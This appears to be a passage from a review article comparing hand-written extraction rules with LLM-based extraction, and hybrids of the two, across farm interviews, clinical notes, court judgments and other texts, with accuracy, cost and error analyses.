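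The LLM system used a quantised version of OpenChat 3.5, a small open model. Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision to save memory. Kwak and colleagues ruled out commercial models because of privacy risks. They chose OpenChat after it outperformed quantised versions of two larger models in a pilot study, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for dialogue.

| Interviews | Rules: precision / recall / F1 | LLM: precision / recall / F1 |
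|---|---|---|
| Pork | 68.5 / 54.6 / 60.6 | 73.9 / 65.1 / 68.9 |
| Crops | 63.8 / 42.8 / 50.7 | 73.3 / 65.7 / 69.0 |
| Dairy | 67.6 / 36.4 / 46.8 | 70.4 / 71.4 / 70.4 |
| Average | 66.6 / 44.6 / 52.7 | 72.5 / 67.4 / 69.4 |

For every 100 true entries, the rules found about 45 and added 22 wrong ones, while the LLM system found 67 and added 26 wrong ones. For these figures, the researchers counted variants such as "wheat" and "winter wheat" as separate entries. When they counted such variants as one entry, F1 was 47.2 for the rules and 63.0 for the LLM.

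The difference in precision was not significant. The LLM had higher recall in all three groups. The 95% confidence intervals for recall overlap on pork (46–69 for the rules and 57–75 for the LLM) but not on crops or dairy. Each interval is based on only three interviews, so the size of the LLM's advantage is uncertain.

On an Apple M1 computer, the rules took 69 seconds on average and the LLM system took 22,987 seconds (more than six hours). With a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the LLM system took 74 seconds, only slightly longer than the rules took on the M1.

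The table lists the errors that Kwak and colleagues describe and the part of the system responsible for each.

| System | Error | Part at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Missed the names of some herbicides | Hand-made list |
| Rules | Missed protein and butterfat percentages given as just "4" and "3" | Rule that required a unit |
| Rules | Filed manure "pits" under handling techniques instead of storage | Similarity scores, partly from embeddings |
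| LLM | Missed some crop names | Hand-made keyword list for dividing the interview |
| LLM | Recorded "radish" as a type of tillage, when "tillage radish" is a crop | The same keyword list |
| LLM | Invented details of a crop rotation | The model, and a hand-written filter that let them through |

The filter in the last row was meant to remove hallucinations, but it accepted any text that shared a single word with the interview, in this case "years". It also checked only text fields, so an invented number or a false "yes" would have passed.

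The errors that Kwak and colleagues traced in the LLM system thus lay largely in its hand-written parts, and a developer could correct them by editing a keyword list or tightening a filter. Those parts may not account for most of the system's errors, because the researchers found it difficult to trace errors into the model and so could explain mainly those that arose outside it. They also give no counts for the different kinds of error.

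Some errors came from the recordings. The speech recogniser often wrote "sows" as "South" and could turn "220" into "two 20", which might also mean two barns with 20 animals each. Farmers also changed their minds as they spoke. One wavered between seven and nine before choosing seven, and a rule that looks for a number finds several candidates in such an answer.

Kwak and colleagues conclude that rules let developers find and fix errors systematically, which they consider especially valuable where reliability and accountability matter. They also conclude that the LLM system is easier and cheaper to maintain. Both could be true if rules make it easier to correct a single error and an LLM makes it easier to adapt the whole system. They did not test either claim, since they do not report how long any repair took or what else the repair changed.

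### Results in other fields

Three of the other comparisons used hospital or clinic notes in languages other than English, and a fourth used English ones:

- Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026), in *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, extracted facts about patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, from notes at a New York hospital group. The facts were age at diagnosis and whether the patient had complications such as a narrowed gut or an abscess.
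- Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*, used German reports to decide who might receive lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The rules and the LLM extracted the same facts, and a shared program turned these into a verdict of eligible, potentially eligible or not eligible.
- Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights*, extracted age, sex, drugs and skin conditions from a Polish children's hospital's summaries, written by three doctors.
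- Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, extracted symptoms, vaccinations and the date an illness began from notes by Japanese primary-care doctors.

The remaining three used other kinds of text. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* compared hand-written patterns with Mistral 7B on messages in which Austrian patients mentioned exercise. Alva Principe, Chiarini and Viviani, in *Enhancing Information Extraction with Large Language Models*, extracted land-registry numbers from Italian property auction notices. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, used computer-generated maintenance records for a rice-processing plant because Raj could not publish real ones.

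The table gives F1 scores, except for lecanemab, the Polish summaries and the maintenance records, where the scores are for accuracy.

| Texts and field | Test set | LLM | Rules' score | LLM's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crohn's disease: complications | 150 notes | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Near tie |
| Crohn's disease: age at diagnosis | 80 notes | GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.93 | LLM |
| Eligibility for lecanemab | 99 reports | gpt-oss-120b | 0.798 | 0.939 | LLM |
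| Patients' messages: type of exercise | 1,000 messages | Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.74 | Rules |
| Patients' messages: duration of exercise | 1,000 messages | Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.67 | Rules |
| Auction notices: properties | 48 notices | Three Claude models | 0.93–0.95 | 0.93–0.95 | Near tie |
| Polish summaries: age | Three doctors' summaries | Llama 3 8B | 0.95 or more | 0.73–0.93 | Rules |
| Polish summaries: drugs | Three doctors' summaries | Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.86 | Near tie |
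| Japanese notes: average of nine categories | 151 notes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.875 | LLM |
| Maintenance records: type of failure | About 400 records | gpt-oss-120b | 0.889 | 0.554 | Rules |

Comparisons outside this table have also had mixed results. The telehealth paper cites two studies of clinical notes in which rules beat LLMs and a third in which neither was consistently better. *Who labels best?* found that LLMs did better on reports about blood clots in the lungs, with an F1 of up to 0.98, compared with 0.81 for rules.

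Papers' conclusions do not always match their results. Tworek and colleagues conclude that rules did better than LLMs on skin conditions, but in their results Llama had an accuracy of 0.88 on the first doctor's summaries, compared with 0.69 for the rules, and the two were almost level on the other doctors' summaries.

### Similar scores with different errors

Two extractors with similar F1 scores can put very different numbers of wrong values into a database. Besides testing on single notes, Schmidt and colleagues tried to find the age at diagnosis of 458 patients using all of each patient's available notes. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.74 and the rules 0.71. Every patient had a known age at diagnosis, so one can roughly calculate from the published precision and recall how many answers were right, wrong by more than a year, or blank.

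| System | Right | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 56% | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 41% | 0% |

GPT-4 gave the right age for slightly more patients than the rules did, but it also gave a wrong age for many more. The rules left the age blank for about a fifth of the patients, and a hospital could have sent those records to a person. The researchers had no access to reports on colonoscopies or tissue samples, so the notes they had may not have mentioned the age for some patients. In those cases, a blank would have been the best answer.

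Mistral also tended to add values in the telehealth study. It reported a distance for 84 messages that contained none, whereas the rules did so for two. For a message that read only "3, 7km–50min", it reported cycling, although the prompt restricted it to activities that the patient had named.

LLMs do not always err in this direction. On the auction notices, Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.93, while the rules had a precision of at most 0.91 and a recall of 0.96. The rules found more of the properties but returned more wrong ones, even though they included special patterns to reject ambiguous passages. One such passage lists two parcels of land followed by two subunits, without making clear which subunit belongs to which parcel.

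### Regular notation

Rules work best when writers record a fact the same way each time. The diabetes patients nearly always gave their heart rate as two numbers followed by "Puls", as in "100-120 Puls". One pattern found all 105 heart rates in the test messages with no false matches. Mistral also found all 105, but added 15 that were not there.

The LLM had more trouble with decimal commas followed by a space. It read "6, 73 Km" as 673 and "2, 11 Km" as 11, although the prompt contained examples of this notation. A pattern that allows a space after the comma reads both correctly.

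Rules have a particular advantage when a text uses regular notation that is rare elsewhere. The Polish doctors often wrote a child's age as "5 4/12", meaning five years and four months. Tworek and colleagues wrote rules for this format after reading some of the summaries. Llama often returned only the years. On the third doctor's summaries, its accuracy was 0.73 for the exact age but 0.93 for the age in whole years. The prompt instructions listed in the paper do not cover the notation, so adding a sentence to explain it might have closed much of the gap.

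Yoshihara and colleagues provide the clearest evidence because they report scores for different kinds of information in the same notes. The table shows five of their nine categories.

| Category | Rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and pain | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.019 |
| Respiratory symptoms | 0.892 | 0.936 | 0.044 |
| Body temperature | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.044 |
| Vaccinations | 0.437 | 0.755 | 0.318 |
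| Date the illness began | 0.168 | 0.895 | 0.727 |

Doctors described common symptoms in similar words, and physicians on the research team had turned those words into patterns. The start of an illness could be written as "yesterday morning", which the system had to convert into a date using the date of the visit. Vaccination histories also varied in wording. Without these two categories, the LLM's average advantage falls from 0.19 to about 0.10.

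### Facts that depend on context

LLMs tend to do better when the meaning of a word or number depends on the text around it. The rules for lecanemab misclassified 20 of the 99 patients in the final test, while the LLM misclassified six. Some of the rules' errors came from unusual ways of saying that a patient had not had a bleed or a stroke, and others came from diagnoses that the doctor was only considering. The rules also confused patients' amyloid values, which help to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, with the laboratory's reference ranges printed beside them. Both are numbers in the same unit, so a pattern that matches only the number cannot tell them apart.

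The LLM's remaining errors mostly concerned the criteria for treatment. For example, it counted psoriasis as an immune disorder that ruled out the drug, and a score of 13 on a depression questionnaire as major depression. Its 94% accuracy was about the same as that of two experienced clinicians, who judged the same reports separately and agreed with the final consensus on 92% and 94% of patients.

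Context can also mislead a model. Raj's maintenance records, like the real plant's, often labelled a repair "Preventive" even though a part had failed. The LLM tended to take this label literally and classify the failure as planned work, which helps explain why it was only 55% accurate on the type of failure. The rules relied on other evidence, such as the part that had failed. The label mattered less for classifying the action taken, where the rules were 93.0% accurate and the LLM 92.5%.

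Raj warns that the test favoured the rules, because the same person wrote the rules' word lists and the program that generated the records. Real records would contain abbreviations that neither includes. The experiment shows that an LLM can do much worse than rules when a misleading label looks informative, but it is weak evidence that the rules would do better at a real plant.

### Effort spent on each system

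Many comparisons involve more work on one system than on the other. Schmidt and colleagues estimate that they spent about two months full-time on the rules for complications, including a medical vocabulary for that task, and another two weeks on the rules for age at diagnosis. They developed the GPT-4 prompt in about a day. The rules matched GPT-4 on complications but did worse on age at diagnosis. The extra time spent on the complication rules may have helped, but the tasks also differ. Notes express age at diagnosis in several ways, including as a year or as the length of the illness.

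Miklitz and colleagues built their rules specifically to measure what the LLM added. They describe small dictionaries of drugs and diseases, simple negation handling and limited number processing. They developed both systems on the same 97 reports, but the rules may still have been weaker than those of a team whose main product was rules. Alva Principe and colleagues, by contrast, credit their rules' strong results largely to the considerable time and effort they put into them.

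Results also depend on the prompt. The first prompt for the Italian auctions often led to confusion between land and buildings. Adding instructions on how to distinguish them raised Claude 3 Haiku's precision by 0.12 and its recall by 0.16. In Wu and colleagues' study of cancer notes, Llama performed worse than the rules on average with its original prompt, but better after the researchers added examples of its errors.

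The telehealth researchers also tested GPT-4.1, but with prompts they had optimised for Mistral. To protect patients' privacy, they used 100 artificial messages generated by Mistral. GPT-4.1 identified 32 of the 33 messages about physical activity but wrongly flagged 29 others. The rules found 31 and flagged no others, if one corrects two counts that the paper seems to have swapped. The prompt for this task was deliberately general and left interpretation to the model. When GPT-4.1 had to name the activity, five of its six omissions were housework or gardening, which were not among the prompt's examples. The results therefore show how well prompts optimised for Mistral worked on GPT-4.1, not the best that GPT-4.1 could do.

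### Size and age of the model

The rules did better than the LLM on the patients' messages and on the ages in the Polish summaries, but in both cases the model had only seven or eight billion parameters. Hospitals often choose small models because they can run them without sending patients' data to another company. A result from such a hospital can be useful to others with the same constraint, but it is weak evidence of how larger models would perform.

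The Japanese study tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with the same kind of prompt. The version with two billion parameters had an average F1 of 0.613, below the rules' 0.685, while the version with 27 billion scored 0.863. Fine-tuning on 500 labelled notes raised the scores to 0.822 and 0.906, so the smaller model also beat the rules.

Very small models may also return far too many entries. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the smallest model, with three billion parameters, had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of 0.4 on hospital notes, so it would add nearly 150 false entries for every 100 true ones.

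A larger model can perform worse than a smaller one. On the auction notices, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.90, while the version with 405 billion did much worse, which the researchers could not explain. On sheets describing hazardous chemicals, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) found a gap of about 18 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of model and settings, and described model choice as the most important factor.

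The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 14 percentage points higher than the rules on eligibility for lecanemab but 33 points lower on the type of mechanical failure. Differences in the texts, prompts and rules can therefore outweigh the choice of model. Raj also ran gpt-oss-120b with low reasoning effort, a setting that makes it generate less reasoning text before answering.

Newer models may improve on these results. The three comparisons published in September and October 2026 used models that were one to two years old. Miklitz et al. and Raj used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Yoshihara et al. used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. None of the models in the table came out in 2026.

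A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes such as reading 6.73 kilometres as 673. But it has little room to improve on rules that already find all 105 heart rates, and it would still need to learn local conventions, such as whether gardening counts as exercise. Where the notation is regular, current models are therefore more likely to catch up with the rules than to beat them by a wide margin. The advantage of LLMs could grow where wording varies.

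### Development time and running cost

The most specific estimates of development time in these studies, over two months for the rules and a day for the prompt, come from the researchers' recollection of one project. The one-day figure leaves out work that both systems shared, such as labelling notes to test them on. Schmidt and colleagues took most of the prompt from guidelines written for human annotators in an earlier study. A team without such guidelines would have to define what counts as a complication before writing either a prompt or rules.

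Rules are usually much cheaper to run. Alva Principe and colleagues calculated the cost of processing one auction notice, which averaged about 10,000 tokens.

| Method | Cost per notice |
|---|---|
| Rules | 0.07 cents |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.4 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 cents |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25 cents |
| Human annotator | 34 cents |

The cheapest Claude model was about as accurate as the most expensive, Opus, so a team that tested only Opus would have greatly overestimated the cost of using an LLM. The researchers sent the same instructions and long worked example with every notice, and these made up more than a third of each request to a Claude model.

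Whether the lower running cost of rules covers the cost of writing them depends on the number of documents. At these prices, rules would save about 0.36 cents per notice compared with Haiku. If they cost €10,000 more to develop than a prompt, they would recover that amount after roughly 2.8 million notices, or after about 39,000 compared with Opus. This calculation ignores maintenance, which could easily change the result for documents whose format often changes.

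Speed matters more when users are waiting or the hospital has no suitable GPU. In the telehealth study, the rules ran on an ordinary laptop processor and took less than 1% of the time the researchers estimated for Mistral. Neither system was much optimised for speed, and Mistral processed each message ten times, once for each task.

### Repairs that nobody timed

None of these comparisons measured how long it took to find the cause of an error, how long the repair took, or how many correct entries the repair damaged. Schmidt and colleagues did review every wrong classification of complications in their test notes, and Miklitz and colleagues had their LLM give a reason and an exact quotation for each fact, which helped them analyse disagreements. Neither group reports how long this took for the rules or for the LLM.

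The groups also disagree about which system is easier to improve. Kwak and colleagues say that rules let developers correct errors systematically, while Alva Principe and colleagues say that going from error analysis to better performance is more efficient with LLMs. They expect rules to need the most maintenance, because developers must test each new rule carefully to make sure it does not break older ones. Both groups draw on experience with their own systems, and neither gives measurements.

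After Alva Principe and colleagues revised their prompt a second time, Haiku's precision rose but its recall fell slightly. They attributed the drop to normal variation in the model's output, without examining whether the revision had caused it. They do not say which properties the model had stopped finding or whether it sometimes missed them with the old prompt too. Repeated runs could have settled this, but researchers often run each system only once, as Kovács and colleagues acknowledge doing in their own experiments, including one on court decisions.

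The usual design of a fair test makes repairs hard to study. Miklitz and colleagues finished both systems before opening the final set of 99 reports and changed nothing afterwards. This kept the accuracy scores unbiased by the test reports, but it meant nobody tried to repair the 20 errors made with the rules or the six made with the LLM. To measure repairs, the researchers would have needed to correct both systems after the test, time each correction, and run the old and new versions on another set of reports.

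## Systems that combine rules with LLMs

A developer can combine rules with an LLM by having the LLM write the rules and then running only the rules. Another option is to run rules on every document and send an LLM only the fields that the rules reject. In the first design, the developer can trace every output to a rule and edit that rule. In the second, this is possible only for the fields that the LLM doesn't handle.

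### How an LLM writes and tests rules

Kovács and colleagues built RuleChef, a program that uses an LLM only during learning. The user supplies a task description, a schema and labelled examples, and the program then goes through five steps.

1. It asks the LLM for a first set of rules. If there are several types of entity, it sends a separate request for each, with examples of that type and counterexamples from the others.
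2. It discards any rule that does not run, does not fit the schema or matches arbitrary text.
3. It runs the remaining rules on the examples and groups the errors into missed entries, false entries and entries of the wrong type.
4. It sends the LLM the current rules, the size of each group of errors and a sample from each, and asks for a patch, which can add, change or delete rules.
5. It tests the patched rules on labelled texts that it has withheld from the LLM. It keeps the patch if F1 does not fall or if precision improves, and then returns to step 3.

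The program has to group errors because an early set of rules can make thousands of them, far more than fit in a prompt. In one round, it reported 84 missed codes to the LLM and gave "nos. 6210/73 and 6877/75" as an example.

The test in step 5 guards against memorisation. An LLM told that "Alice" was missed could add "Alice" to a list of names, which would fix that error and few others. The test uses only overall scores, so a patch that breaks some correct entries can still pass if it fixes enough others. A patch that lowers F1 can also pass, as long as it raises precision.

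When two finished rules match the same words, the one with the higher priority takes precedence. If their priorities are equal, JAPE goes by the order of the rules in the file, whereas RuleChef uses the rule with the higher precision on the withheld texts. A rule that matched only twice, correctly both times, has a measured precision of 100%, but two matches are too few to rely on. RuleChef therefore uses a cautious lower estimate that depends on the number of matches. At the usual 95% confidence level, two correct matches out of two give an estimate of 34%, and 95 out of 100 give 89%. Finally, RuleChef tries removing each rule in turn and drops those whose removal does not lower F1.

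Every entry the finished system extracts comes from a rule, so a developer can trace it to a pattern and to exact words, as with hand-written rules. The developer can't trace why the LLM wrote the pattern that way, but can correct the pattern without knowing this. The table shows some of the rules RuleChef produced for court decisions, with their results on the withheld texts.

| What the rule matches | Precision | Matches |
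|---|---|---|
| Dates that begin with a day number | 0.95 | 362 |
| A title such as "Mr" or "Dr" and a capitalised name | 0.93 | 69 |
| "no" and a case number | 0.86 | 22 |
| Institutions on a list, such as the BBC and the House of Lords | 0.47 | 30 |
| Initials with full stops | 0.35 | 17 |
| A capitalised name after "lives in" or "resides in" | 1.00 | 12 |

The developer can use the measured precision to decide where to start. The list of institutions contained words such as "Parliament" on their own, and the pattern for initials also matched ordinary abbreviations.

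### Results on European court decisions

The decisions came from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a collection of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had marked personal information. RuleChef learned 22 rules from 1,000 passages of at most 600 characters each, in about 12 minutes and with fewer than 20 LLM calls. Kovács and colleagues then ran the rules on 127 complete judgments and compared the results with those published for two neural networks.

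| System | Training on this task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleChef's 22 rules | 1,000 short passages | 0.738 | 0.719 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 1,013 complete judgments | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| RoBERTa name tagger, off the shelf | None | 0.441 | 0.906 |

The fine-tuned model had far more text to learn from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using rules. Still, a court that anonymised its judgments with these rules alone would fail to remove 28% of the marked passages and 17% of the information that directly identifies a person.

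Scores differ greatly between types of entity, which the average does not show. Dates, quantities and codes such as case numbers have a recognisable format, while identifying people, organisations, places and demographic details such as a profession depends on meaning. The researchers tested several versions of the program on 600 short passages and gave separate F1 scores for the two groups.

| Version | F1, defined by format | F1, defined by meaning | Rules | LLM calls |
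|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of rules only | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 | 8 |
| With patches, all accepted | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 | 12 |
| With patches, tested on withheld texts | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 | 14 |
| With an LLM coordinator, three rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 | 19 |
| With an LLM coordinator, eight rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 | 33 |

The coordinator is an LLM that reviews the scores after each round, criticises rules and proposes merging or removing them.

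An LLM can write a good pattern for dates from what it learned in training, but its first rules for names and organisations were almost useless. Accepting every patch improved the rules for names and organisations but damaged those for dates and codes, presumably because the LLM fitted them to the errors in the prompt. Testing the patches improved both groups. Smaller differences in the table mean little, since each figure comes from a single run. The nine rules in the last version are not necessarily easier to read than 36, because a merged rule can contain several patterns.

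When the same LLM extracted the entities directly, it scored 57.4 on those defined by meaning, about ten points above the best set of rules. It did worse than the rules on entities defined by format, and it took about 1,500 milliseconds per text, compared with 0.6 for the rules.

### Three sentences of feedback

A developer can edit RuleChef's patterns by hand, or attach a comment to a rule and let the LLM revise it. Kovács and colleagues tried the second method after reading the rules and finding three faults. The rule for quantities matched case numbers such as 1432/03, the rule for codes missed application numbers without "no" in front, and the rule for initials matched abbreviations. They wrote a one-sentence comment on each fault, and RuleChef revised the rules in 92 seconds with two LLM calls.

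| Type | Feedback | F1 before | F1 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 | +29.8 |
| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 | +3.4 |
| People | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 | +0.6 |
| Dates | No | 85.1 | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 | −2.7 |

The faulty rule for quantities had looked perfect on the held-out texts, where it matched only twice, both times correctly. With so few matches, automatic testing could not reveal the fault, but a person could find it by reading the pattern.

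The researchers report that F1 varies by about 3 points when they repeat the learning process, even for entities defined by format. This variation comes from what the LLM writes, since the same rules always give the same output. The fall of 2.7 points therefore means that the new rules must have changed some entries for demographic details. A second attempt with the same three sentences might not affect demographic details, or might make the results for another type worse, and the small gains for codes and people might disappear. The gain for quantities is about ten times the usual variation, so it very probably reflects the feedback.

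RuleChef instructs the LLM to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, but the LLM may not comply. As with hand edits, a developer can compare the outputs before and after a revision and restore the earlier version of any pattern whose revision caused errors. The paper does not report which change affected demographic details, or how many individual entries the revision fixed and broke.

### Other systems in which LLMs write extraction code

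*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues more generally that an LLM should produce code instead of results, because the code then serves as an explanation that an analyst can read, test and correct. It also argues that the code cannot hallucinate after validation, and that any remaining error is a programming error. This is true of values that the code copies from the text, but the LLM's mistaken assumptions can become programming errors. When these errors cause missing entries, they are as hard to notice as in any other set of rules.

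Some projects give the LLM only part of the rule writer's job. Shi and Bucher (2025), in *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System*, had two LLMs pick out sentences that could help someone write rules for detecting infections after surgery. The models found 98% and 99% of the sentences that annotators had marked, but only 10% and 8% of the sentences they picked had been marked. Many of the others were still useful. In samples of 100 of these from each model, the researchers judged only 15 and 24 irrelevant. The LLMs also suggested keywords that covered every passage the existing rules matched, though some, such as "thickening", were far too general until the researchers tightened the instructions. Shi and Bucher did not measure the keywords' precision and describe them as still far from the optimised rules.

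Another approach is to have an LLM extract values from a sample of documents and then write patterns that reproduce them. *An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (2026) does this for computer logs, using a large model to extract the values and a smaller one to write the patterns. The large model often normalises the values. It may return "file" where the log contains "FileObject", and a pattern that only copies text cannot always reproduce such a value.

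Code that runs without calling an LLM can fail badly on varied documents. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM writes a program once, and the program must pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy before anyone uses it. The researchers tested the system on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of suppliers, many of them poorly scanned. With patterns alone, the program got 20.3% of the key fields right, including only 10.1% of customer names. When it instead called an LLM to extract each field, it reached 80.0%, the same as sending the whole task to the LLM. The pattern-only version was mainly a baseline, so more careful rules might have done better.

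*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) describes an agent that automatically looks for ways to divide work between code and an LLM. The agent tries replacing individual LLM steps with Python code, or uses code to shorten a document before the LLM processes it.

*Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) develops this last idea into a complete system. An LLM writes Python rules that find the relevant passage, and another LLM extracts the answer from it. To find a company's sales growth, for example, one rule might return the income statement and another the text around "net sales". The system selects a cheap set of rules that works on a sample of documents. It applies these rules to a new document one at a time, and after each one a small LLM checks whether the text found so far is enough to answer the question. If no combination of the selected rules finds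 enough text, the system uses all the original rules.

Scout averaged an accuracy of 0.90 on six collections, including court opinions and financial reports. Evaporate-Code+, an earlier method in which LLM-written programs return the answer directly, scored 0.29. It fails whenever the answer does not appear word for word in the text. An LLM agent that worked through every document in full scored 0.89, but would cost $206 to $2,338 per question for 1,000 documents, compared with $0.20 to $3.43 for Scout. An LLM judged whether answers were correct. For four of the collections, LLMs also supplied the reference answers, and people checked only those on which two LLMs disagreed.

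LLM-written rules can overfit the sample they come from. Lin and colleagues found that Scout's accuracy was 1.7 points lower on other documents than on its sample. When a general-purpose coding agent both wrote and selected the rules, the gap was 5.5 points.

A developer can trace how Scout selects a passage, but not how the LLM reads it. If an answer is wrong, the developer can see which rule selected the passage and whether the passage contained the right value. If it did not, the rule needs editing. If it did, the LLM misread the passage, and the developer is back to rerunning requests and changing prompts.

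### Rules first, then an LLM for rejected fields

In the second main design, rules process every document and an LLM handles only what they reject. *Who labels best?* tested this design on 2,923 reports of scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists at 14 German hospitals wrote the reports using a template that offered fixed options for fields such as the clot's location. They then copied the text into another program, where they could edit it.

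1. The rules look in each of 14 fields for an exact match with one of the permitted values.
2. If they find one and it does not contradict another field, they accept it as valid.
3. If the report does not give the information, they mark the field as missing and leave it blank.
4. If there is text that fits no permitted value, or two fields contradict each other, they mark the field as invalid.
5. An LLM processes the report for the invalid fields and must return values that the schema permits.

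The companion paper *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* adds that the program merges the LLM's answers into the rules' table field by field, which leaves valid entries unchanged.

Of 40,922 entries, the rules marked 146 as missing and 769 as invalid. The invalid entries occurred in 420 reports, so the system needed 85.6% fewer LLM calls than one that sent every report to the model. The figures for the combined system are medians across the 22 LLMs tested.

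| System | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Best two LLMs alone | 0.98 | 99.4–99.5% |
| Rules, then an LLM | 0.99 | 99.8% |
| Eight radiologists | 0.92 | 99.5% |

The rules look much worse by F1 score than by accuracy because they got nearly all entries right and failed on a small number of difficult ones. Two radiologists could determine the correct value for 647 of the 769 invalid entries, and the typical LLM recovered 88% of these. The most common remaining error was that the LLM chose a value for a field the radiologists could not resolve, when it should have left the field as invalid.

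About 98% of the entries remain as traceable as in a purely rule-based system. The other 2% come from the LLM, so the database should record which component supplied each value. Rewording the prompt can change only the entries that the rules have rejected. If many radiologists edit a phrase in the same way, a developer can add a rule for it, which makes those entries traceable too.

### A reference standard built from the rules

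The researchers accepted the rules' valid entries as correct when they built the answer key, and the two radiologists reviewed only the 769 invalid ones. This favours the combined system, which keeps about 40,000 valid entries unchanged, so all of them count as correct. An LLM working alone is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with one of these entries, even if the rules misread the report.

The researchers responded by auditing 400 randomly chosen valid entries against labels that radiologists had recorded independently. The two agreed in 399 cases, and in the other the radiologist had made the mistake. Since none of the 400 entries was wrong, the true error rate is probably below 0.75%.

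This is good evidence that the rules rarely made silent errors. It does not establish whether the combination is more accurate than the best LLMs alone, because its lead is only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. An error rate of 0.4% among the valid entries would be compatible with the audit and could eliminate that lead. The audit also drew only on reports in which the rules had accepted every field, so it left out the 420 reports with irregular text, where silent errors might be more common.

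The saving in LLM calls does not depend on the answer key. The 88% recovery rate also does not depend on the rules being right, because the two radiologists themselves judged the invalid fields, without seeing the LLMs' answers.

### Rules that fail without a warning

This design works only if rule failures are detectable. The template made them detectable because any text outside a short list of permitted values had to be an exception. In free text, a rule returns nothing both when it does not recognise the wording and when the document lacks the information. A developer can send every document with a blank result to the LLM, but that will be most documents if most lack the information. A false match is worse because it looks like a success and never reaches the LLM. The solar rules, for example, would have accepted "devices showed power conversion efficiency" as a metric without warning.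 For reports that are mostly free text, *Who labels best?* suggests using an LLM as the main method.

In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) extracted the description of the crime from Slovak criminal verdicts. Courts often mark the start of this passage with a phrase such as "is found guilty that", printed with spaces between the letters. The researchers wrote patterns for 40 opening and 2 closing phrases, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash only where the patterns found nothing. They tested the methods on 400 verdicts that law students had annotated.

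| Method | Returned a description | Description at least 95% identical to the students' |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini on every verdict | 98.75% | 91.75% |
| Patterns, then Gemini | 99.5% | 92.0% |

The patterns found nothing in about 12 verdicts and returned a poor match in about 30. Only the 12 went to Gemini, so the poor matches stayed in the results and the combination could not have scored much above 92.5% with any model. The combination still did as well as Gemini alone while using the LLM for only 3% of the verdicts.

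Scout and RuleChef can each make more failures visible. Scout uses a small LLM to judge whether a passage is sufficient, though this LLM can also make mistakes. RuleChef measures the precision of every rule, so a developer can accept matches only from rules above a chosen precision and send everything else to an LLM. Kovács and colleagues tested rules on questions from bank customers, where the task was classification rather than extraction. Their 126 rules classified 62.5% of the questions with a precision of 97.6%. In another test, RuleChef learned only from an LLM's answers, without labels. After 50 LLM calls, it had 40 rules that covered half of the questions with a precision of 96%. Rules learned this way can reproduce the LLM's mistakes.

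### Rules that check an LLM's output

Many systems reverse the order and use rules to check what an LLM returns. The simplest checks concern form. In the project on Italian tax judgments, fewer than 3% of replies were malformed and fewer than 5% broke the schema. Piccioli and colleagues sent the affected judgments to the LLM again until the output passed. The pipeline in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), which extracts data on solar cells from research papers, retries up to three times and includes the error message in each new request.

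Checking content is harder. Bendová and colleagues asked Gemini to copy the description of the crime exactly, but in a sample of 100 outputs only 26 were identical to the source. Most of the others differed by a few characters. A program therefore finds the matching passage in the verdict and stores that instead of the model's version. This guarantees that every stored description is a real quotation with a known position, but the quotation may still start or end in the wrong place. Gemini sometimes included text that came after the description.

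An LLM can attach a real number to an invented measure, an error that *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) calls a phantom metric. Searching the source for the number and its supporting quotation misses this error. The paper adds a check on the measure's name, but a report can contain both the name and the number even if they don't belong together.

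Rules cannot check some extracted fields. Piccioli and colleagues could check citations against the judgment, but not the model's summary of the judge's reasoning. They note that checking the summary would take a second LLM, which might also hallucinate. They also used rules before the extraction to exclude judgments that were very short or contained phrases indicating that the case had ended without a decision. This reduced the number of judgments from 401,349 to 328,605. If such a rule excludes a judgment by mistake, later checks cannot detect the error because the LLM never receives that judgment.

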